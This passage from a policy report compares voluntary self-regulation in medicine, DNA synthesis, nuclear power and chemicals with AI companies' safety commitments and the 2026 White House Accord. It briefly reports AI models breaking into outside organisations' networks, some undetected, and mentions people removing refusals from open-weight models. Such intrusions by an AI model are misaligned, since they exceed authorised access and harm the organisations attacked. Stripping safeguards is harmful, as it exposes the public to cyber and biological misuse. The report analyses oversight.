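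The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in 1976. Institutions that took NIH money for this research had to follow the guidelines or risk losing it. Private companies that took none could follow them voluntarily, and several submitted their plans to the NIH for review. They had commercial reasons to cooperate, since they would later need government approval to sell their drugs and Congress was considering bills to regulate them, though none passed.

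Some local governments did bind the companies. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, required everyone in the city who worked with recombinant DNA to follow the NIH guidelines and take some extra precautions. Experts had written the guidelines, but a citizens' panel with no specialists in the field helped decide whether they were strict enough for Cambridge. The panel questioned scientists for months before recommending these rules.

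The best-known test of the funding condition came in 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to use altered genes to treat two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding. It could punish him for work done abroad because he depended on American grants, but it could have done little to a doctor who paid for his own research.

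### He Jiankui

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to protect them from HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to do this until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Chinese ministry guidelines from 2003 also ruled out implanting embryos used in research, but carried no criminal penalty.

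Other scientists condemned He Jiankui almost unanimously after his announcement. Several American researchers had known about his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but there was no obvious authority for them to alert. The professional consensus was clear, but it did not stop him.

In December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine without a licence. The court relied on a licensing law, like the one used to convict Frank Dent, rather than a law on gene editing. China later amended its criminal code, and since March 2021 anyone who implants a gene-edited human embryo can face up to seven years in prison.

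Prosecutors could charge He Jiankui under a medical licensing law because his experiment involved patients. If a developer published a dangerous model against the advice of nearly every other AI researcher, prosecutors might have no similar law to use. Even if they had one, a prison sentence wouldn't remove the model from the internet.

### DNA suppliers agree on a protocol

A biologist can order custom DNA online by sending a company the sequence she wants. In 2002, researchers in New York built a working poliovirus from published genetic data and purchased DNA, without starting from live virus. Some companies were by then checking orders for dangerous sequences, but others weren't, and in 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short piece of smallpox DNA for delivery to a house in London.

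Nucleic acid suppliers wrote their first common rules themselves. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that seven firms formed a consortium in 2006, partly to reduce misuse and partly to get sensible regulation before anything bad happened. They had reason to worry about clumsy laws, because a 2004 smallpox statute arguably also covered the related virus used in the vaccine, and a supplier feared that filling an innocent order could mean helping someone commit a serious crime. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

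A group of German companies then drafted a stricter code, under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. In 2009, two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper method in which software would compare orders with a preselected list of worrying sequences. They would keep the list updated, but nobody would review the results. This could have led competing firms to lower their standards, but critics said the method was worse than what many firms already did, and the two manufacturers withdrew it within months. That November they helped found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol closely resembled the German code. Members compare each order with databases of dangerous organisms, have an expert review the matches, check the customer and keep records for eight years.

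The IGSC has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity for making genes. That is impressive for a voluntary standard, but a poor measure of safety, because a customer with bad intentions needs only one supplier who will fill the order. If 95 out of 100 suppliers would refuse it, a customer who tried them at random would have about an even chance of success after 13 attempts, unless someone noticed the refusals. In 2004, the geneticist George Church proposed a central clearing house to look for related orders placed with different companies.

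Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In an FBI-approved exercise, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Industry representatives objected that the orders came from a real biosecurity organisation, which a supplier could reasonably trust. The exercise suggests that a company can follow a common protocol and still miss what it is looking for, though it doesn't show that the 36 companies would have supplied a terrorist.

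In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack gives a supplier's view of competitors that don't screen their orders. His company does, which costs money, delays some deliveries and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that doesn't screen may get the sale instead. He wants Congress to make screening compulsory, which would also suit his company because it already bears the cost.

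### A promise by the customers

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins published a set of commitments, which more than 170 eventually signed. The signers promised to buy DNA only from suppliers that follow standard screening practices. This pressured suppliers outside the IGSC to screen without anyone having to regulate them, since those that didn't would lose these customers.

Nobody checked whether signatories kept the pledge, and there was no penalty for breaking it. A laboratory could sign, switch to a cheaper supplier that didn't screen the following year, and probably face no consequences. The signatories were also the customers least likely to order something for a weapon. Their promise could make screening more profitable, but identifying the person it was meant to stop would require every supplier to screen, including those with no customers who had signed.

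### Making DNA screening compulsory

An American advisory board recommended in December 2006 that the government tie research funding to the use of suppliers that screen. Officials chose voluntary guidance instead, partly because they thought it would be easier to update than a law. *Double-Edged DNA*, in Issues in Science and Technology, similarly argued for voluntary rules because regulations are slow to write and hard to change when technology moves quickly.

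The government issued its guidance in 2010 and didn't revise it until 2023. The IGSC updated its own protocol in 2017 and again in 2020, so the industry was somewhat quicker. But even a voluntary rule stays current only if someone has the staff and the motive to revise it.

The Biden administration attached the funding condition in 2024. Its first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Nine days after that date, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the condition within 90 days. The White House published the new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It won't take full effect until October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation.

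NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, with screening software that NIST has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated attacks. Flagged orders go to federal authorities such as the FBI, so someone is more likely to notice a customer who tries one company after another.

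The penalties are much heavier than expulsion from a consortium. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The government can also treat a false claim of compliance as fraud.

But the policy doesn't cover a laboratory that pays for its own DNA, and the NIH guidelines left the same gap in 1976. *A risk-based framework* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private laboratories may screen everyone, since running two systems is a nuisance, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen.

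Some biosecurity experts found other gaps. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, relays a report in *Science* in which Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy but worried that someone could divide an order into pieces too short to trigger a check. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones, so laboratories can keep using those they already have. Someone could also alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has a great deal to do in a short time, and its funding is not guaranteed.

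Congress could close the funding gap. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding rules. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, the rules would cover every supplier that sells to American customers, and inspectors would audit suppliers and test their screening. The House has its own bipartisan bill. By mid-November, NTI was hoping Congress would combine the two bills and pass them early in its next term.

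The European Commission proposed compulsory screening for synthetic DNA in December 2025 as part of a wider Biotech Act. Mehta and Hopkins (2026) report in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that the requirement would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. For the United Kingdom, they list only guidance from October 2024, which asks suppliers and users to carry out checks but has no comparable means of enforcement.

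| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening is a condition of federal research money, with full effect from October 2027 | Privately funded buyers and suppliers that serve only them |
| European Union | The Commission has proposed a duty for all suppliers | Everyone, until the proposal becomes law |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance | Anyone who chooses not to follow it |
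| China | No national screening policy, though some large suppliers belong to the IGSC | Suppliers that haven't joined |

American rules also affect foreign suppliers. American buyers purchase roughly 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, according to Mehta and Hopkins, so a Chinese or European company that wants their business has a good reason to screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins think a rule covering the whole American market might reduce the risk from about half of all orders worldwide. However, ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's suppliers at about 34%, and a supplier there that doesn't sell to Americans could ignore American rules.

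In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a more modest goal on behalf of Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want suppliers and governments to avoid publishing details that would help someone find the rest. Withholding those details is sensible, but it also makes it harder for customers and journalists to identify the suppliers that don't screen and hold them to account.

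In an open letter in June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined many scientists in asking Congress to make screening of DNA orders compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. Unlike a check inside an AI model, this screening works regardless of which model the customer used. Someone who has removed the refusals from an open-weight model must still get the DNA. The proposal would not address cyberattacks, and it is convenient for the AI companies because most of the cost would fall on another industry.

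### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed both the industry and its regulator and told the companies to set higher standards for themselves. Nine months after the accident, the electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

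The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team, including engineers from other companies, to each nuclear plant about every two years. The team watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant and shows the grades to the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A chief executive whose plant has come last must face peers whose plants he has put at risk. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them.

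Reactor operators depend on one another financially as well as for their reputations. Under American law, if a nuclear accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator in the country must contribute. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor. Even a careful operator therefore has a direct financial interest in how well other operators train their staff.

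Staying outside INPO would also be very difficult. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires each operator to have insurance to clean up its site after an accident. The industry's mutual insurer expects the companies it covers to belong to INPO and considers their INPO grades when it sets premiums. No statute requires a company to join, but one that refused could have trouble getting the insurance it needs to keep its licence.

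The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could act against a member that ignored it, as it did with the company that ran Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then rejected the recovery plan as inadequate and complained to the company's board of directors. The company's two most senior executives soon left.

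Rees credits INPO with real improvements but thinks its influence depended on the NRC. The history of Peach Bottom supports him. INPO found the problem early and knew far more about the plant than the public did, but the company made serious changes only after the regulator shut down the reactor.

INPO and the NRC both missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages staff to be honest with inspectors but prevents people who live near a plant from reading the inspectors' criticisms.

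### Which of these conditions AI shares

| Field | Who wrote the limit | Who stood outside | What made it bind | What happened to someone who ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Doctors, largely through state boards | People without a licence | A criminal statute | A fine for Dent, prison for He Jiankui |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists, then the NIH | Private companies | Research funding, and law in some cities | Cline lost some of his funding |
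| DNA synthesis | Suppliers, then governments | Suppliers that don't screen, and their customers | Membership, and now American research funding | Usually nothing; some won extra business |
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | No American operator | Insurance, shared liability and a licensing regulator | The NRC shut Peach Bottom, and its executives left |

Like nuclear power, AI has few leading suppliers. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so they could inspect one another as INPO's members do. The group may not stay small, since the number of models above the American computing threshold is likely to grow quickly.

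Training such a model also has a choke point, because it takes a very large number of specialised chips. A government could require the owners of large data centres to check that customers have a licence before renting them computing capacity for training. But a developer needs the data centre only until the model is trained, whereas DNA suppliers can check every order, and a person who wants more DNA has to order again or own a machine. Once the developer publishes the model's parameters, other people can copy them without asking any supplier.

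The most important thing the United States lacks is a regulator with general authority over the release of AI models. The NRC could shut Peach Bottom because the plant needed a licence to operate. The Commerce Department did force Fable 5 offline, but it used an export power that wasn't designed for licensing models. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model, so a European version of INPO would have some official power behind it.

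AI companies also compete much more directly than electricity companies did in 1979. Most electricity companies had a local monopoly, so they could let another company's engineers visit a plant without risking the loss of customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn a great deal that OpenAI could use. Independent inspectors would reduce this problem, but they would know less about how the newest models work.

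Congress could apply the nuclear industry's shared liability to AI by requiring every developer above some size to contribute after a disaster caused by any one of them. Anthropic would then have a financial reason to care about Meta's safeguards, whether or not Meta had signed any agreement. Insurers would struggle to set the contributions, since AI has caused too few disasters for them to price the risk, and a careful developer might reasonably resent paying for a reckless one. A developer that had no money or operated from another country could escape the levy.

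We can't infer from these cases how often self-regulation works. Historians write about Asilomar and INPO because they were notable, and there are probably many unstudied professional codes that nobody followed. A list that included the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme might look less encouraging. Even the apparent successes are hard to interpret. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines within a few years because recombinant DNA seemed less dangerous than scientists had feared, so the absence of a disaster may be due more to the biology than to the rules.

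## Whether voluntary rules change conduct

To find out how well voluntary rules usually work, researchers have to compare many companies that joined a scheme with similar companies that didn't. They have done this most thoroughly for industrial pollution, because American law makes factories report their toxic emissions whether or not they belong to a scheme. For AI, researchers have mostly had to check what companies publish about themselves.

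### Why a careless company might join

Economists and political scientists often describe a self-regulatory scheme as a club. Its members take on some obligations, such as extra safety tests, and in return share a good reputation that non-members can't use.

Suppose membership in a voluntary scheme brings a company $20 million a year in extra business. Real safeguards cost $30 million a year, and the paperwork costs $1 million. A careful company that already has the safeguards gains $19 million a year by joining. If nobody checks, a careless company can gain the same amount by doing only the paperwork. It may need the good name more, so it may be keener to join. Economists call this adverse selection. Careful members may also cut their spending on safeguards once they have the label, which is called moral hazard.

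The club could inspect its members and expel those without safeguards. The careless company would then have to spend $31 million to earn $20 million, so it would stay out. Customers could trust the label again, but the careless company would be no safer than before. A strict club changes that company's conduct only if membership is worth more than the safeguards cost.

Companies that don't join a voluntary scheme can still benefit from it. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, and that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. If some companies pay to repair that reputation,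 the others benefit for free. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) reports that the companies that stayed out of the industry's scheme tended to be small or to make few chemicals, and Lenox suspects that their absence didn't worry the public much. The absence of a small AI developer could matter much more.

### A test in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The scheme listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices.

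Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but hadn't expelled any for this by the time King and Lenox wrote.

King and Lenox studied 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory's emissions with the amount they would expect from a factory of that size in the same line of business. Companies in Responsible Care owned about a third of the factories.

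Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the scheme, as the theory of adverse selection predicts. But so were large companies and those with well-known names, which had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. The scheme therefore seems to have attracted both companies that wanted to improve the industry's image and companies that wanted to deflect criticism of their own pollution.

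Joining Responsible Care didn't seem to speed up improvement. From 1990 to 1996, members improved slightly more slowly than non-members, relative to their sectors, by about a ninth of a standard deviation. The gap was larger in another comparison. After the program began, the yearly rate at which non-members cut their toxic emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by about 2.

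Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the period. The association could truthfully have cited this drop as a sign of success, but only a comparison with non-members shows why that would have been misleading.

Members may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't record. For instance, they may have reported their emissions more carefully, and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox therefore also compared companies with their own earlier records. In that test, members' slower improvement relative to their sectors was no longer statistically significant. But most members had belonged from the start, so the test depended on the minority that joined or left later. King and Lenox found no sign that Responsible Care made its members cut pollution faster, but it would be less safe to conclude that the program made pollution worse.

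They also suggest that Responsible Care may have helped by drawing campaigners' attention to the companies that hadn't joined. If so, the scheme changed conduct mostly at those companies.

In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger published two studies of roughly 3,000 American chemical plants, in which they tried to correct for differences between members and non-members. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16% but reduced its accidents by about 70%. This may be because an accident can destroy the owner's plant, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution.

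If that is right, voluntary rules work best against harms that would also seriously harm the company. An AI developer has strong reasons to stop its own agents from breaking into another company's network during a test, because everyone will know whose agents they were. It has weaker reasons to prevent a crime that nobody may ever trace to its model.

### Outside checks and legal pressure

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade-association schemes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). Their results suggest that a credible threat of expulsion changes who joins. Responsible Care attracted more polluting companies, while a forestry scheme whose association had expelled members attracted cleaner ones. Four schemes are too few to rule out other explanations, and a scheme can have cleaner members without having reduced their pollution.

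Some schemes require outside inspection, such as ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, which certifies a factory only if it passes an audit by an independent firm. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. They tried to correct for the possibility that better-run facilities may be more likely to seek certification, but no statistical correction is certain to remove this difference entirely.

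An experiment avoids the problem by assigning companies at random. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new way of paying auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories had to pass an environmental audit. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it.

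The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories in Gujarat, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment shows that an outside audit may be worth very little if the company being audited controls the auditor's income. Because the audits were compulsory, it doesn't show whether companies would volunteer for honest ones.

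Pressure from regulators also seems to help companies keep voluntary promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some had reported their own violations to the government and promised to police themselves. They were more likely to keep this promise if regulators inspected them often and if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment, and less likely if they had a poor record of obeying the law. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but can't replace it.

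King took a similar view in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, writing that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often have outsiders check compliance. He also mentioned a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped to reform Responsible Care. By October 2002, the industry had replaced the scheme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The early results therefore describe Responsible Care without outside checks and don't show how well the reformed version worked.

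### How AI companies scored on their 2023 promises

In 2023, the Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how much evidence each company had published by the end of 2024 that it was keeping its commitments.

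The research team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what that company had published. They agreed on about three-quarters of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. For example, the companies had promised to protect children without saying how. Meta got the point for that promise because it worked with child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

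The average score was 53%. The table gives the best-known companies' scores and shows which companies later signed the White House's 2026 accord.

| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Signed the 2026 accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No |
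| xAI | Not scored, as it hadn't signed | Yes |

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the trained parameters) from theft. Eleven scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with those results.

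Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk named in the commitments. They were also the only two to show that they had a way to share non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. This is surprising because a company that wants people to claim such a reward has good reason to advertise it.

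A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Apart from one commitment about public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. A high score can also mean little. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but several of them didn't make models that produced either. Among the eight companies that did, the average score was still 84%.

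The larger problem is that the scores don't measure what the commitments changed. OpenAI might have done everything that earned it 83% without signing anything. To find out, Wang and colleagues would have needed scores from before the companies signed and from companies that never did. They asked for future commitments to be more precise and better matched to what each company does, with public evidence that companies are keeping them. They also suggested a report six months after signing.

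### Audits of the Seoul commitments and safety frameworks

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other dangerous industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and few companies had put a number on how much risk they would tolerate. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

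Many of the audit's criteria demanded more than the companies had promised in Seoul, so the low scores don't mean that companies broke two-thirds of their promises. The audit also assessed documents, so a company could score well and then ignore its own framework. But the results suggest that companies could have improved their frameworks considerably by copying one another, which a good industry club should make easy.

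In April 2026, Rost rated the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks together as one system. He rated it "failing" on four of six dimensions. One of the four was accountability, because no outside body can make a company justify its safety decisions or punish it for bad ones. He rated the system somewhat better on whether anyone can correct a dangerous model, since companies have delayed or restricted some releases themselves. His ratings don't show which companies kept which promises.

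Audits of frameworks also go out of date quickly because companies can rewrite the frameworks at any time, as Anthropic did when it changed its commitment to pause development. The 2023 and 2024 pledges are now useful mainly as a record of how such promises work. The main American pledge since then is the White House Accord.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign.

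The accord followed the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which some of the affected organisations never noticed, according to PYMNTS. Jennifer Nash found that American trade associations imposed environmental codes only in industries the public distrusted or considered unsafe. The AI companies seem to have had a similar motive, since an incident at one laboratory can bring regulation on all of them.

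Each company agreed to set up four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the first as monitoring models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

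The accord has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review explains that the accord sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of compliance. It doesn't name auditors or specify their qualifications, and companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and three of them are working on the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. By early December, none of the six appeared to have published an audit under the accord, so outsiders could not yet judge whether it had changed anything.

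### What the accord can and can't do

The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies agreed to it while the FRONTIER Act was still in committee, and they can start work without waiting for an agency to write rules. National Law Review adds that a general requirement for effective controls and independent tests may last longer than a law that specifies how to build a model. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. If Congress does so, the companies' early experience could show which kinds of audit are useful.

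A public promise also lets other people hold a company to it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a statement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the accord should give people more confidence in AI. If Meta skipped its audit, customers and journalists could quote that statement back to him, and the FTC might treat the broken promise as deceptive. The board committee could help too, because directors who have read an auditor's warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them.

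The main weakness is that the auditor may not be independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its safeguards, or limit the audit to areas where it expects to do well. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors and disclosure of their conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from rules that favoured established auditors, but the Gujarat experiment independently supports her concern about conflicts of interest.

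Two weeks before the accord, Miranda Bogen of the non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology made a related criticism. She said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" (quoted in Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). These tools included common ways to measure risk and a duty to fix whatever the testers find. Under the accord, a board committee should make sure the company fixes problems, but nobody outside the company can require it to.

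The auditor's task is also narrow, as it is under the Illinois law. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a developer designs a filter to block only half of all requests for help with cyberattacks, and it blocks half, the auditor could truthfully report that the filter works.

The accord comes closer than the 2023 commitments to what Wang and colleagues asked for in one respect. It is aimed mainly at companies that train or deploy the most advanced models, whereas the 2023 commitments also covered companies that mostly didn't develop models. But it is still vague about what counts as keeping the promise, and it gives the public no way to check whether companies have kept it.

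### Whether the AI audits agree with the older studies

Both the AI audits and the older studies show that companies can join the same scheme and behave very differently. OpenAI and Apple signed the same commitments, but their scores differed by 70 points. Both kinds of evidence also suggest that a company can easily claim to have kept a promise that has no measurable target, whether the promise is to reduce waste or to protect children.

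Six of the companies that Wang and colleagues scored belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. Those six averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. This seems to contradict the older studies, in which Responsible Care attracted the worse performers.

However, the Forum's founders were already among the leading AI companies, and large companies can afford more people to write safety reports. Forum membership also helped companies earn one of the 30 points, but that explains only about 3 percentage points of the gap. King and Lenox measured pollution, whereas Wang and colleagues measured disclosure. Responsible Care members might have done very well if someone had scored chemical companies on their published safety policies.

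We also can't tell from the scores whether the accord has attracted the more careless companies. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign, but their scores were close to those of several companies that did. With only six signatories, one unusual company could change any average.

The older studies are therefore a better guide than the AI scores to what the accord is likely to achieve. They give some reason to expect that outside audits will help, and good reason to doubt audits by firms that the companies choose and pay. Short and Toffel's results suggest that the signatories are more likely to keep their promises where a regulator is already watching them, as the EU's AI Office is. But all of this evidence comes from factories, where inspectors can measure emissions, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure a dangerous capability.

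Better evidence would require the same measurements for companies inside and outside the accord, preferably from before and after it began. King and Lenox had such data only because a law made factories report their emissions. The state laws on reporting AI incidents could eventually provide similar data, because they also cover developers that haven't signed the accord. If the states publish enough detail, researchers could compare signatories with other developers. They would have to allow for the possibility that careful companies notice and report more incidents, just as careful factories may have reported more pollution.

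## Developers whom the standards do not reach

A voluntary scheme can improve every company that joins it and still do little to protect the public if someone outside it offers the same dangerous capability without limits. How much this matters depends on how capable the outsiders are and whether anyone can bind them without their consent.

### Who is outside

The Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord each leave out some developers. According to TechCentral, xAI is the only major frontier laboratory outside the Forum, but it signed the accord in September. Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but did not sign the accord. TechCentral evidently wasn't counting Chinese laboratories, none of which signed the accord.

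Some developers disagree with the idea of restricting access. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, publishes the weights of its GLM models. Its founder, Tang Jie, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers. The company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, so even a signatory may publish a model that nobody can withdraw.

The American companies OpenAI and Google have also published the weights of some of their less capable models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that a voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but apparently doesn't yet cover open ones.

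The largest group is probably the small firms that download an open-weight model, train it a little further and build it into a product. Most want to make something harmless, such as a chatbot that answers tax questions. A firm that removes a model's refusals and sells the result might have three employees, and nobody will have asked it to commit to any professional standards.

### How far behind they are

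Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. It compared models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't clearly better. If the best open model on 1 May was about as good as the leader on 1 January, the lag on 1 May was four months.

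Epoch AI used a generous test for "about as good". It resampled the benchmark scores to allow for uncertainty, and an open model passed if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. If the test had required a higher best estimate than the older leader's, the average lag would have been six months. Even six months may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. Closed laboratories also don't always release their best models.

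A general index may also be a poor guide to any particular danger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested hacking directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lagged the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. The institute also tested models on simulated company networks. One network required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this second result weaker evidence because it has few such networks. The networks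 also have no active defenders, so success on them doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-defended company.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at 6 to 7 months as of October, and Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder.

A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had measured, and AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, it beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models. If the lag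 stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities would appear between January and April 2027, but it could easily take longer this time.

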